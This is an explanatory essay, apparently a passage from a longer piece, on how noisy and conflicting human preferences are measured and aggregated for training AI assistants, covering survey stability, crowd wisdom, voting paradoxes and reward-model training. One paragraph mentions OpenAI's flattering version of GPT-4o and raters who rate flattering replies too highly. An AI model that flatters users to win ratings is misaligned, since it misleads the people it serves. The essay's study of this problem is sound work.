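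Among the half of respondents who knew less about politics, instability accounted for 51 percent of the variation, so the average was a slightly better guide to their views than one of their own answers. Among the more knowledgeable half, it accounted for only 38 percent. People's views on immigration and marijuana were fairly stable, while their views on unions were the least stable.

A company could also use what it knows about someone's other opinions. If it knew exactly where a person stood on the left-right scale, its error would fall from 56 to 42, slightly less than the error from asking the person once about the issue. When Lauderdale and colleagues allowed for two dimensions of ideology instead of one, ideology accounted for 24 percent of the variation, which would reduce the error to 32. Asking the person about the issue twice would still give a smaller error, 22.5.

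These figures depend on the method. Lauderdale and colleagues assume that each person has a position on a hidden continuous scale and picks the option whose range contains it, so the percentages describe that scale and not the raw answers. With only two interviews, they can't separate wavering from a real change of mind. They also expect people's views on less prominent issues to be less stable. The percentages could be quite different for preferences about an assistant's tone.

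Some of the instability was in how far respondents wanted policy to move rather than in which direction. When Lauderdale and colleagues merged the options into three (left of the status quo, the status quo, and right of it), ideology's share rose from 14 to 20 percent, and instability's share fell by the same amount. Ines might likewise always want blunter replies than she gets but be inconsistent about how blunt.

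### Combining one person's answers with the average

A company doesn't have to choose between Ines's own answer and the population's average. It can combine them by giving her answer a weight of w and the average a weight of 1 − w. The expected squared error is then

$$w^2\sigma^2 + (1-w)^2\tau^2$$

This is smallest when

$$w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2} = \frac{56}{101} \approx 0.55$$

which gives an error of (56 × 45)/101, or about 25. Statisticians call this partial pooling. If the average is 5 and Ines answers 9, the best estimate of her usual answer is 5 + 0.55 × 4, or 7.2. It is closer to the average than her answer was because someone who gives an extreme answer has probably been pushed that way partly by the mood of the day.

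The company should rely more on Ines's answers as it collects more of them. Five answers have an average error of 9, so their weight rises to 56/65, or 0.86. The table gives each method's error and its square root, which shows the typical size of a miss. For comparison, people's answers typically differ from the average by about 10.

| Target | Method | Squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|
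| Population's average | One answer each from 1,000 people | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| One person | Population's average | 56 | 7.5 |
| One person | One answer of their own | 45 | 6.7 |
| One person | One answer, partly pooled | 25 | 5.0 |
| One person | Five answers of their own | 9 | 3.0 |
| One person | Five answers, partly pooled | 7.8 | 2.8 |

To use partial pooling, even a company that cares only about Ines needs other people's answers to estimate the average, and repeated answers from many of them to estimate τ² and σ². Repeated answers help much less for estimating the average itself. With a budget of 1,000 answers, asking 1,000 people once each gives an error of 0.10, while asking 500 people twice each gives about 0.16. So a company should keep finding new people to ask if it wants a good default, and go back to the same people if it wants to serve individuals.

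Partial pooling reduces error on average, but it makes estimates worse for people whose wishes really are unusual, because it pulls everyone's estimate towards the middle. If people's differences follow a bell curve, a single answer of their own would be a better guide than the pooled estimate for about 9 percent of people. A default already serves these people worst. More answers from them would solve the problem, but an assistant that assumes they are typical may not ask.

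The model also assumes that the average of Ines's answers describes something she wants. If she alternates between wanting a 2 and wanting an 8, five answers might average about 5, which wouldn't suit her on any day.

### Endless guesses from one person

Research on guessing games uses the same model for a different purpose. The statistician Francis Galton found that when visitors to a 1906 livestock show guessed the weight of an ox, their average guess was within a pound of the truth. Psychologists call the average of many people's guesses the outer crowd, and the average of one person's repeated guesses the inner crowd.

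*The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments* (Van Dolder and van den Assem, 2018) compares averaging one person's guesses with averaging different people's guesses, using about 1.2 million guesses from visitors to Dutch casinos. In the last seven weeks of 2013, 2014 and 2015, the casinos displayed a giant champagne glass full of imitation pearls, diamonds or casino chips, and offered €100,000 for the closest guess at how many there were. Many people guessed more than once, and the average of their first two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone.

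Asking different people worked much better. Suppose the whole population's average guess misses the truth by b. The squared error of one person's endless guesses is b² + τ², because averaging removes only that person's occasion noise. The squared error of the average of T different people's guesses is b² + (τ² + σ²)/T. These are equal when

$$T = 1 + \frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}$$

Van Dolder and van den Assem estimated that T was between 1.59 and 2.06, so averaging endless guesses from one person would be only about as accurate as averaging one guess each from two people. Part of this gain came from people getting better with practice. After removing that part, they put T between 1.46 and 1.57, which means τ² was about twice σ².

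With the figures for American opinion, T would be 1 + 45/56, or 1.8. So asking Ines about a political issue forever would reveal less about the average American's view than asking two people. But it would reveal everything about her own usual view, which is what an assistant serving her would need. A person's stable difference from everyone else is an error in a guessing game, but it is part of the answer when the target is that person's preference.

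*Harnessing the wisdom of the inner crowd* (Herzog and Hertwig, 2014) describes a 1930s experiment in which the psychologist J. Stroop had people rank identical-looking weights by heaviness, with some returning up to 50 times. Averaging one person's rankings improved accuracy as much as averaging different people's. People had hardly any stable differences in this task, and because the weights looked alike, they couldn't remember and repeat their earlier rankings. One person's mistakes were therefore as independent of each other as different people's mistakes.

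People can usually remember their earlier answers, so the timing of the questions matters. In the casino data, averaging two guesses that someone entered together reduced squared error by 16 to 18 percent, compared with about 30 percent for guesses more than five weeks apart. People chose when to guess again, so the delay may not explain the whole difference. Still, if a company asks Ines the same question five times in one afternoon, the noise variance of her average answer is probably greater than σ²/5, because the same mood affects all five answers.

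### An error that everyone shares

The casino guesses also show that averaging cannot remove a bias the guessers share. In 2015 the glass contained 22,186 chips, but the geometric mean of more than 400,000 guesses was 41,278, or 86 percent too high. The geometric mean is an average that gives less influence to enormous guesses; the ordinary mean was more than ten times the true number. With that many guesses, random variation should have shifted the geometric mean by well under 1 percent, so nearly all of the error was shared bias. About half of the individual guesses were closer to the true number than the geometric mean was.

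In the two previous years the geometric mean was 19 and 32 percent too low, but it was closer to the true count than 84 to 90 percent of individual guesses. So the organizers couldn't have corrected the 2015 result by assuming that crowds always miss in the same direction. They knew about the bias only because they knew how many chips were in the glass.

A company that averages ratings of AI replies has no such number to check the average against. If most people rate a flattering reply too highly, asking more people will only measure their mistake more precisely, and asking Ines again won't help if she makes the same mistake. Careless raters may make the error worse if they tend to err in one direction, as Ghafouri and colleagues suggest they do when judging harm. OpenAI wouldn't have learned what was wrong with its flattering version of GPT‑4o from more thumbs-up ratings.

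### Tastes have no common right answer

Every guess about the casino chips was an estimate of the same number, so guesses that are too high can cancel guesses that are too low, and the average is close to the truth when the guesses share little bias. But if Ines wants a bluntness of 8 and her neighbour wants a 2, neither is mistaken, and their average of 5 isn't a better answer than theirs.

So research on the wisdom of crowds doesn't show that a population knows what Ines should want. But because people's tastes overlap, other people's reactions may still help predict hers. *The surprising power of neighborly advice* (Gilbert et al., 2009) tested this with students. In one experiment, women predicted how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date with a male student. As TIME described it, some saw the man's photograph and a short profile listing his favourite film and food, while others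 saw only how another woman had rated a date with him. The women who saw the rating made more accurate predictions. The same thing happened when 88 students predicted how they would react to another student's evaluation of them.

Harvard Magazine's *Pleasure by Proxy* (2010) reported the improvement as 30 to 60 percent. Participants didn't expect it and thought information about the event itself would be more useful. In Harvard Gazette's *Do you know what makes you happy?* (2009), Gilbert concluded that people are "better off knowing how much someone else enjoyed it".

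This is good evidence that people are bad at forecasting their own enjoyment, but weaker evidence about whether a population is a better guide to Ines than she is. The women were guessing from a photograph and a profile, and Gilbert and colleagues compared those guesses with someone else's experience, not with the woman's own experience of an earlier date with the same man. The students were also probably more alike than a company's users worldwide. If Ines has never tried a blunt assistant, other people's reactions may predict hers better than she can. Once she has used one for a week, her own reaction is much stronger evidence.

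Müller-Trede, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues studied this more directly in *The Wisdom of Crowds in Matters of Taste* (2018). They found that simple averages of other people's judgements helped predict what a person would like. In one experiment, 108 people listened to pieces of music, according to IESE, Müller-Trede's business school. In another, people watched clips of short films, forecast how much they would enjoy the films, and rated them a week later.

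In their mathematical model, whether this works depends on how well people can tell what they will like, how varied the crowd is, and how similar its tastes are to the person's own. IESE Insight adds that almost anyone's opinion helps with unfamiliar things, that it is better to ask people with similar tastes about familiar ones, and that even a small crowd is enough.

In the largest test, *Social learning strategies for matters of taste*, Analytis, Barkoczi and Herzog (2017) simulated ways of predicting which of two jokes a person would find funnier. They used data from 14,000 people who had each rated the same 100 jokes, divided these people into communities of 250, and varied how many of each person's own ratings the prediction could use.

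Copying a randomly chosen person predicted someone's choice of jokes about 54 percent of the time, barely better than a coin toss. Following the average of the whole community worked much better for people with mainstream tastes, predicting more than 70 percent of their choices. For people with unusual tastes, it did worse than chance, so they would have laughed more if they had avoided the jokes that others recommended.

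Giving more weight to people with similar tastes beat the simple average only once a person had rated about 15 jokes. With fewer ratings, there was too little information to tell who was similar. Relying on the single most similar person worked poorly even with more ratings, because the apparent similarity was partly luck.

These results agree with the variance model's predictions. The population is a good starting point for serving a stranger, but its usefulness depends on how much the stranger has in common with it, which only the stranger's own answers can show. The simulation makes predicting a stranger's choices look slightly harder than it is, because each person rated each joke only once and occasion noise would have made even a perfect predictor miss some choices.

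People can also predict other people's tastes, and those predictions can be right or wrong. Fujisaki, Honda and Ueda (2022), in *A simple cognitive method to improve the prediction of matters of taste*, propose improving them by using a person's "inner crowd", meaning several guesses made by the same person. If Ines's neighbour guesses twice how much Ines will like a film, the average may be more accurate because both guesses are estimates of the same thing. A more accurate prediction doesn't mean the neighbour should decide what Ines watches.

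### Unstable citizens and a stable public

Political scientists have argued for decades about what causes the occasion noise in people's opinions. In 1964 Philip Converse reported that many people's answers to policy questions changed so much between interviews that these people seemed to have no meaningful views. In 1975 Christopher Achen replied that vague questions could make stable views look unstable, and that correcting for this measurement error revealed much more stability. In 2008 Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder found evidence for Achen's argument. When they averaged each person's answers to several questions on the same subject, people's views looked far more stable.

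Averaging reduces noise whatever its source. The variance σ² is the same whether Ines has a fixed view and misreads the question, or has no fixed view and answers honestly. The distinction matters to anyone trying to serve her, because a clearer question would help if she misread the old one, but not if she has no fixed view.

Turney (2021), in a chapter of *Party Placement Knowledge and the Nature of Mass Belief Systems* written with Sean Freeder and Gabriel Lenz, tests whether survey questions are to blame for unstable answers. They reasoned that if the questions were to blame, everyone's answers should be about equally unstable, so they compared people who knew where the parties or candidates stood on an issue with people who didn't. They used surveys from the United States and Britain that questioned the same people more than once.

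An American survey from 1972 and 1976 included four questions on economic policy. Averaging each person's four answers, rather than using a single answer, raised the correlation between the two years from 0.43 to 0.61, much as Achen's side would expect. But the correlation was 0.88 among people who correctly placed the presidential candidates on all four issues, and only 0.36 among those who correctly placed them on none. Across all the sets of four economic questions that Turney and colleagues examined, the correlations for these two groups averaged 0.82 and 0.34. Measurement error can't easily explain such a large gap, since everyone answered the same questions. Turney and colleagues conclude that most of the instability is in the opinions themselves, and that only about 20 to 40 percent of Americans hold stable views on many policy issues.

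This is strong evidence against the idea that nearly everyone has settled views that surveys fail to detect. But question wording could still explain part of the gap, because a vague question may be clearer to someone who knows which party supports which answer. People who knew the parties' positions also held more extreme views, which tends to raise correlations. However, Turney and colleagues found the same pattern with other measures of stability. On abortion and some other issues, even people who didn't know the parties' positions had moderately stable views.

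Turney and colleagues estimate that 20 to 40 percent of people have stable views, while Lauderdale and colleagues find that 56 percent of the variation in people's answers is stable. Both can be right if some people's views are very stable and others' are hardly stable at all.

Turney and colleagues also found that people who knew the parties' positions tended to have stable views only when they agreed with their own party. Some may have chosen a party because of their views, but others may have adopted the party's views. Millions of other people may therefore share a person's stable difference from the population.

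The public as a whole looks much steadier than its members. *Is Public Opinion Stable?* (Druckman and Leeper, 2011) cites two books from 1992. One found a "remarkable degree of stability" in Americans' collective preferences, and the other found that individuals' answers varied randomly. The paper gives three reasons why researchers reach different conclusions.

The simplest reason an average can look stable is that random errors cancel, even if nobody has an opinion. If 1,000 people each toss a coin to choose between a blunt reply and a gentle one, the share choosing the blunt reply will nearly always be between 47 and 53 percent, so it will change little from one survey to the next.

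Another reason is that researchers study different issues. Polling companies mostly ask about prominent issues while they are in the news, and people tend to have firmer opinions on these. Researchers who run persuasion experiments often choose obscure issues because they want to see opinions change.

The most interesting reason is that opposing influences can cancel too. Druckman and Leeper describe an experiment in which about 1,300 Americans gave their opinion of the Patriot Act twice, about ten days apart. The act expanded police and surveillance powers after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Some participants read arguments that it helped prevent terrorism, while others read that it threatened civil liberties. The experimenters, Dennis Chong and James Druckman, also led some participants to form weak opinions and others to form strong ones.

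Participants with weak opinions moved towards whichever argument they had read most recently, and often switched sides when they read the opposite one. Because similar numbers had read each side, these shifts mostly cancelled out, and average support on a seven-point scale was 4.40 the first time and 4.38 the second. Someone who saw only the averages would have concluded that nobody had changed their mind.

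These changes were systematic. The average stayed the same because the experimenters had balanced the arguments, and it would have moved if everyone had read the same one. Newspapers may also balance arguments. Chong and Druckman found that *The New York Times* mentioned the two arguments about equally often from 2001 to 2005. A population's average is a stable target only while the influences on it remain balanced or people's opinions are strong enough to resist them.

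A stable opinion is not necessarily a good one to act on. Participants with strong opinions kept them partly by dismissing opposing arguments. Druckman and Leeper warn that such people can be closed-minded, which might be as bad as holding opinions that change with every message.

### When people's errors are not independent

The formula (τ² + σ²)/N assumes that one person's answer doesn't depend on another's. If the errors of any two people have a correlation of ρ, the expected squared error of the average becomes

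$$(\tau^2 + \sigma^2)\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{N}\right)$$

With the figures for American opinion and a correlation of only 0.05, the error for 1,000 people would be about 5.1 instead of 0.1, no better than the error for 20 independent people. Asking a million people would barely reduce it. For example, if a company surveys its users during a week of frightening news, they may all want gentler replies than usual, and a larger survey won't correct for that.

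People can also influence each other. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues tested this in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011) with 144 students in Zurich, in groups of 12. The students answered factual questions, such as how many murders there had been in Switzerland in 2006, and earned money for accurate answers. They answered each question five times, and between answers they saw either nothing, the group's average, or everyone's individual estimates.

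Seeing other people's estimates made the students' estimates more alike, but didn't make the group's combined estimate significantly more accurate. The students also became more confident. In some cases their estimates clustered so closely around a wrong number that the true value lay near the edge of their range or outside it. Someone asking the group for advice would have seen broad agreement and trusted it too much.

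Later research is more favourable to social influence. *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence* (Jayles, Sire and Kurvers, 2021) found that people's estimates improved by similar amounts whether they saw all the other estimates or only an average. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants, including the one in Zurich, to find out why studies disagreed. It concluded that the effect depends on the first estimates and on who influences whom. If a few people's first estimates are wildly too high, giving some people more influence than others can help, because the wild estimates then usually count for less. If the estimates are more evenly spread, unequal influence does more harm than good.

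All of these experiments used questions with correct answers. Lorenz and colleagues chose such questions because otherwise they couldn't have told whether influence made people wiser or only more alike. If Ines's friends persuade her to like blunt replies, she may be as right about her own taste as she was before. But her answer is no longer independent of theirs, so a company learns less from it about people who haven't met her friends.

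Influence can also change the average. Lorenz and colleagues cite research on music showing that almost any song of average quality can become a hit if listeners see how often others have downloaded it. If a company labels one style of reply as its most popular, that style may become even more popular. An assistant that talks to everyone could have the same effect without a label.

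## Whether a group has a consistent preference at all

When ten thousand users rate bluntness from 0 to 10, their answers always have an average. RLHF usually collects choices between pairs of replies instead, and a group's majority choices can contradict each other even if each member's choices are consistent. When that happens, careful measurement won't reveal which reply the group prefers, because no reply wins a majority against every other.

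### Three majorities that form a circle

Suppose a company is choosing how its assistant should answer people who panic before a presentation. The assistant can be blunt, be gentle, or start by asking a question. The users fall into three equal groups:

| Group | 1st choice | 2nd choice | 3rd choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Blunt | Gentle | Question |
| B | Gentle | Question | Blunt |
| C | Question | Blunt | Gentle |

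Groups A and C prefer the blunt reply over the gentle one, groups A and B prefer the gentle reply over the question, and groups B and C prefer the question over the blunt reply. So whichever reply the company picks, a two-thirds majority of its users would prefer one specific alternative. This is a Condorcet cycle, named after the Marquis de Condorcet, who described it in 1785. The choices of May's students formed the same kind of cycle when they judged marriage partners by three qualities.

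Voting in rounds would only hide the problem, because whoever sets the order of the votes chooses the result. If users first choose between blunt and gentle, blunt wins and then loses to the question. If they first choose between gentle and the question, gentle wins and then loses to blunt.

Like the choices of May's students, these majorities don't fit any set of scores, so a reward model can't represent them. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) proved in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, if no vote is tied, some set of scores agrees with every majority choice exactly when there is no cycle.

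### What Arrow's theorem rules out

The company might look for a better rule than majority voting. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for turning people's rankings into a group ranking can meet all of these conditions when there are at least three options and at least two people:

- It works whatever rankings people have, and always produces a group ranking without circles.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
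- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two, and not on what they think of a third.
- No single person's ranking always decides the group's.

Majority voting breaks the first condition, as the three groups show. Other rules, such as the Borda count, break the third. The Borda count gives an option one point each time someone ranks it above another option. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) applies it to five people's rankings of three colours. Two people rank red first, then green, then blue. Three rank blue first, then red, then green. Red wins with 7 points, ahead of blue with 6 and green with 2, although most people put blue first. If green weren't an option, blue would beat red by three votes to two, even though nobody had changed their mind about red or blue.

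Arrow's theorem rules out only a method that would work for every possible group, and many real groups have majority preferences that form a consistent ranking. The theorem also concerns only rankings, which leave out how strongly people feel.

*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies Arrow's theorem and a related result by the economist Amartya Sen to RLHF. Sen's result suggests that letting people choose their own settings may not prevent conflict. Suppose at most one person can have a blunt assistant. Ines would like nobody to have it, but would rather have it herself than let her impressionable neighbour have it. The neighbour thinks bluntness would do Ines good, so he most wants her to have it, then himself, then nobody. If each can accept or refuse bluntness for themselves, Ines will choose nobody over herself, and her neighbour will choose himself over nobody. But both would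 rather Ines had it than the neighbour, so every outcome is rejected in favour of another. Sen proved that no rule can always respect two people's rights to make such choices for themselves and also follow unanimous preferences. This matters only when people care about each other's settings, which they probably seldom do with an assistant's tone.

### Adding up how strongly people feel

If the company can compare strengths of preference between people, it can add them up. Totals are ordinary numbers, so they can't go round in a circle. Suppose the typical member of each group values the replies like this:

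| Group | Blunt | Gentle | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| C | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| Total | 15 | 11 | 12 |

The blunt reply wins. Two thirds of users would still prefer the question, but they care less about the difference than group A does.

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that a group has to add scores in this way if three premises hold:

1. Each person's preferences between gambles are consistent enough that the person acts as if maximising the expected value of some score, called a utility.
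2. The group's preferences between gambles are consistent in the same sense.
3. If every person is indifferent between two gambles, so is the group.

The group's utility must then be a weighted sum of its members' utilities, apart from a constant that affects no choice:

$$U = w_1u_1 + w_2u_2 + \dots + w_nu_n$$

If the group must also favour any change that benefits someone and harms nobody, every weight is positive.

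A forum post, *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, applies this to Yudkowsky's proposal for extrapolating humanity's wishes. It warns that an AI using any other method could make a choice that is bad for everyone. For example, suppose an AI judges every outcome by how well the worse-off person does. It can give Ines and her neighbour 4 each, or toss a coin to give one of them 10 and the other nothing. Both prefer the toss, which is worth 5 to each on average, but the AI rejects it because one of them would end up with nothing. Someone who cares about equality might think the AI is right, and would then reject Harsanyi's premises.

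### Whether this makes the group the easy part

In the discussion about aligning AI with animals, one participant used Harsanyi's theorem to argue that the hard part is aligning an AI with an individual. Once researchers can do that for one person, the participant argued, they can repeat the process for everyone and add up the results. The participant called this the single best way to combine preferences, given some assumptions about rationality, and saw no similarly simple solution for an individual.

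Miller replied that people demonstrably aren't rational in the required sense. He also thought that groups had no more reason to accept this method than to dissolve their countries and hand unlimited power to a United Nations that promised to apply the theorem fairly. His first objection also makes it harder to align an AI to one person. If Ines prices one gamble higher but chooses the other, she may have no single utility function to add to anyone else's.

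A more basic problem is that the theorem doesn't give a unique answer, because it doesn't set the weights. Utilities, like a reward model's scores, also have no natural unit, so doubling all of Ines's numbers would double her influence on the total.

Group A's scores cover a range of 8 points, group B's cover 5 and group C's cover 4. Group A may care more, or its members may just use bigger numbers. If the company rescales everyone's scores to run from 0 to 10, the winner changes to the question, with a total of 18 against 17.5 for blunt and 12.5 for gentle, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

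According to the forum post, people would first have to agree on how to put their utilities on a common scale. Knowing each person better wouldn't settle this. Even if an AI could predict every choice Ines and her neighbour would ever make, those predictions wouldn't show whether her disappointment was worse than his. The participant was right that solving the individual case would help a great deal, but somebody would still have to make an ethical decision about how much each person counts.

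### What reward-model training does with disagreement

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved in 2023 that standard reward-model training applies the Borda count, and they also show how its ranking can differ from a ranking by average utility. They call anything that affects people's choices but isn't given to the reward model "hidden context". This includes who is answering, and could also include their mood or how they interpret the instructions.

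In one of their examples, users value three replies, here called X, Y and Z, as follows:

| Share of users | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average utility | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Average win rate against the other two | 60% | 65% | 25% |

X has by far the highest average, and 60 percent of users prefer it to Y and 60 percent prefer it to Z. But 90 percent prefer Y to Z, which gives Y the best overall win rate. Standard training therefore ranks Y first, assuming unlimited data and that every pair is compared equally often. The Bradley-Terry formula, fitted to these choices, predicts that about 54 percent of users will choose Y over X, but only 40 percent do.

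There is no cycle here, and the majority agrees with the average utilities on every pair. The fitted ranking is wrong because it depends on which other options people compared. X would win if Z were removed. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that this is a particular problem for language models because they tend to produce many versions of the same answer, and adding near-copies of one reply can change the scores of the others. Researchers have proposed giving less weight to similar replies, but someone then has to decide which replies count as similar.

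The choice of which pairs to compare matters even more when preferences form a cycle. If annotators compare every pair of the blunt, gentle and question replies equally often, the reward model gives all three the same score. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that the result changes when some comparisons are missing. Suppose nobody compares the question with the blunt reply. The scores then rank blunt first, gentle second and the question last, and imply that 80 percent of users would choose blunt over the question, when only a third would.

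Many developers take a majority vote on each pair before training, which changes the rule again. Halpern and colleagues explain that the reward model then ranks replies by how many majority contests they win. In the example above, this would put X first but still leave the three replies in the cycle tied. They also prove that a reward model can rank one reply above another even if every annotator prefers the second, which no ordinary voting rule would allow. This can happen because the model scores replies by their features, so its scores for different replies depend on each other. The proof doesn't show that this happens often.

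Even so, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that standard training ranks replies by average utility if people's disagreements follow the same random pattern for every reply. It goes wrong when some replies divide people more than others do. In their example, an assistant helps students apply to college, and most of its users are wealthy. Most would rather not read about a grant for low-income students, so training makes the assistant mention it less, even though a few students badly need to know about it. But giving little weight to extreme preferences can also protect everyone else from a small group that wants something dangerous.

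### What choices leave out

Choices between pairs of replies often don't contain enough information to train an AI on average utility. Suppose the gentle reply is worth 0 to everyone, while the blunt one is worth 3 to half the users and −1 to the other half. Users split evenly, but the blunt reply is better on average. If the blunt reply were instead worth 1 to half of them and −3 to the rest, they would still split evenly, but the gentle reply would be better on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this example to prove that even unlimited comparisons can't always identify the option with the highest average utility.

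Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much users can lose as a result. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best average utility any assistant could achieve to the average utility the method achieves. A distortion of 2 means users might get half the benefit they could have had.

In their model, each reply is worth between 0 and 1 to each user, and users choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula. A number β sets how reliably they pick the reply they value more. If each user makes only one comparison, the worst-case distortion of any method is at least

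$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

When β is 2, a user picks a perfect reply over a worthless one 88 percent of the time, and the formula gives 1.31. When β is 5, the user does so more than 99 percent of the time, and the formula gives 2.53. The company can therefore lose more when people choose more reliably. People who sometimes pick the worse reply do so more often when they care little which one they get, so the frequency of their mistakes shows how strongly they feel. Someone who never makes mistakes reveals only which reply they prefer. Occasion noise therefore helps the company learn how strong Ines's preferences are, although it makes her ranking harder to learn.

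Standard RLHF does worse than this minimum. Gölz and colleagues found that its distortion is at least about twice the minimum when β is high. If developers limit how far training can move the assistant from its starting point, as they usually do, the distortion can grow exponentially with β. An alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, nearly achieves the minimum. It looks for a mixture of replies that no other mixture would beat in a vote. For the three groups in the cycle, the assistant would be blunt, gentle and inquisitive a third of the time each. This treats the groups equally, but Ines would get a random tone whenever she panicked.

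These are worst cases, and typical losses could be much smaller. The model also assumes an answer to the question Harsanyi left open. Every user's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and β is the same for everyone, so the model treats a user who chooses more consistently as caring more.

Asking each person more questions would help. Gölz and colleagues note that if the Bradley-Terry formula is right, many repeated comparisons from one person would reveal the gaps between that person's utilities. Halpern and colleagues say that, under certain assumptions, even two comparisons per person can be enough to work out the mix of preferences in a population. They also suggest recording how long people take to choose, which can indicate how strongly they feel.

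### How often majorities really form cycles

In theory, if every possible mix of rankings of three options is equally likely, the chance of a cycle is exactly 1 in 16, according to *Probability calculations under the IAC hypothesis* (2012). Liu and colleagues proved that when people's rankings are random, the chance of at least one cycle approaches certainty as the number of replies grows. Within limits, this remains true if some replies are more popular than others. They conclude that reward models will fail to represent human preferences accurately.

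That conclusion goes too far. Real people's preferences have a lot in common, and elections provide much less evidence of cycles:

- In *On the prevalence of Condorcet’s paradox* (2025), Barbaro and Kurella examined 253 electoral polls from 59 countries and found no robust evidence of a cycle in any of them.
- *BallotRank* (2026) looked for a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other option in a majority vote. There was one in 536 of 538 American elections and 1,056 of 1,070 Scottish ones.
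- *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) cites a review of 37 earlier studies, which concluded that cycles are possible but probably not widespread.

Cycles sometimes occur in large groups. Kurrild-Klitgaard (2001), in *An Empirical Example of the Condorcet Paradox of Voting*, found one in a poll that asked Danish voters whom they wanted as prime minister.

Outside politics, Condorcet winners are less common. *BallotRank* found one in 74 percent of 22,309 polls on a free voting website. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) found one 86 percent of the time in a varied collection of real rankings, including sports results and ratings of cities. In another 8 percent of cases, an option tied with at least one rival and lost to none, so a missing winner doesn't always mean a cycle.

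The closest evidence about AI comes from *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026), in which professional designers ranked images that four AI models had made from the same prompt. Five designers ranked each set of images by one of nine criteria. Majority preferences formed cycles on 6 to 15 percent of prompts, depending on the criterion, compared with 21 percent for random rankings. In three other datasets, the rates for panels of five were 11 percent for sushi, 15 percent for films and 6 percent for the quality of AI images.

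With only five judges, many of these cycles could be accidents. Nearly half of the designers' votes on pairs of images split three to two, so one person could have reversed the result. Zhu and colleagues think the designers weakly share a single ranking and differ from it at random. They also argue that the low rate of cycles rules out rival factions, which doesn't follow. If three designers shared one taste and two had the opposite taste, there would be no cycles at all, because the same two designers would lose every vote.

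Research on training AI with cyclic preferences is not always evidence that such preferences are common. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026), for example, built its cycles artificially by judging different pairs of responses on different qualities, such as honesty and helpfulness. Its experiments show that a model can learn a cycle, but they don't show that users' preferences contain one.

A cycle may also not matter when it occurs. Liu and colleagues give an example in which three replies form a cycle but a fourth beats them all, so the company can use the fourth. With thousands of possible replies, there may well be a cycle, but it could be among replies nobody would want to use.

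### Whether asking more people helps

Asking more people can show whether a cycle is real. If 55 percent of users prefer one reply to another, a random panel of five will favor the other reply about 41 percent of the time, but a panel of 1,000 will do so less than 0.1 percent of the time. Larger panels would remove many of the accidental cycles in data like the designers' rankings. But if two thirds of all users prefer each reply in a circle to the next, a larger survey will confirm the cycle.

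The company also can't learn how to compare one user's disappointment with another's by surveying more people. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend the worst-case result of Gölz and colleagues. They show that when each person makes only one comparison, the limit remains no matter how many people the company asks. This holds even if the assistant can give different users different replies but has no information about them that would help predict their preferences.

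The company can do better if it knows something useful about its users. Suppose half of them value only blunt replies and half value only gentle ones. Any single default, even a random mixture, achieves half of the possible benefit, but the company can achieve all of it if it knows which kind of reply each user values. Brodkey and colleagues developed a method that learns from one comparison per user and serves many overlapping groups at once. They tested it on comparisons simulated from people's ratings of four coffees. The worst-served group got about 93 percent of the benefit of the best single choice for that group, compared with about 78 percent under ordinary Nash learning. The method works best when the members of each group want much the same thing, so Ines would gain little if the company put her in a group whose tastes she didn't share.

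## Whether a model can learn how one person differs from everyone else

An assistant can serve Ines better than a good default does only if it can predict where her preferences differ from the average. Developers hope that personalised reward models can learn this from her past choices. Researchers can test this by hiding some of a person's choices and checking whether a personalised model predicts them better than a model fitted to everyone. On real users' choices between AI replies, recent methods have improved on the shared model by between zero and about two percentage points. Some benchmarks show much larger gains, but the users in those benchmarks never chose between the replies.

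### Shared directions and personal weights

Most users make far too few choices to train a separate reward model for each of them. Many methods therefore train a small set of reward functions on everybody's choices, and use each person's own choices only to learn how much each function matters to that person. LoRe, short for low-rank reward modeling, is a 2025 method of this kind. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, describe how it works:

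1. An existing reward model turns each prompt and reply into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents the text. In their tests the list has 4,096 numbers.
2. Training finds a few directions among these embeddings. A reply gets a score for how far it lies along each direction. One direction might correspond to warmth and another to brevity, but they needn't have such simple meanings.
3. Each user gets a weight for each direction. In LoRe, no weight can be negative and each user's weights must add up to one.
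4. A reply's reward for a user is the weighted sum of its scores. Training adjusts the directions and weights until the rewards, put through the Bradley-Terry formula, fit the recorded choices.

If reply y scores s₁(y), s₂(y) and so on along K directions, its reward for user u is

$$r_u(y) = w_{u,1}\,s_1(y) + w_{u,2}\,s_2(y) + \dots + w_{u,K}\,s_K(y)$$

Ines's weights in this formula mix what she shares with other users and what is distinctive about her. Eldagla and colleagues' own method, Reward Basis Decomposition, separates the two:

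$$w_u = \bar{w} + \delta_u$$

The population part, w̄, is the same for everyone, and the personal part, δ_u, is how user u differs from it. Weights can be negative, so a single direction can describe both people who like warmth and people who dislike it. The method penalises large personal parts, which pulls each user's weights towards the average, much as partial pooling does.

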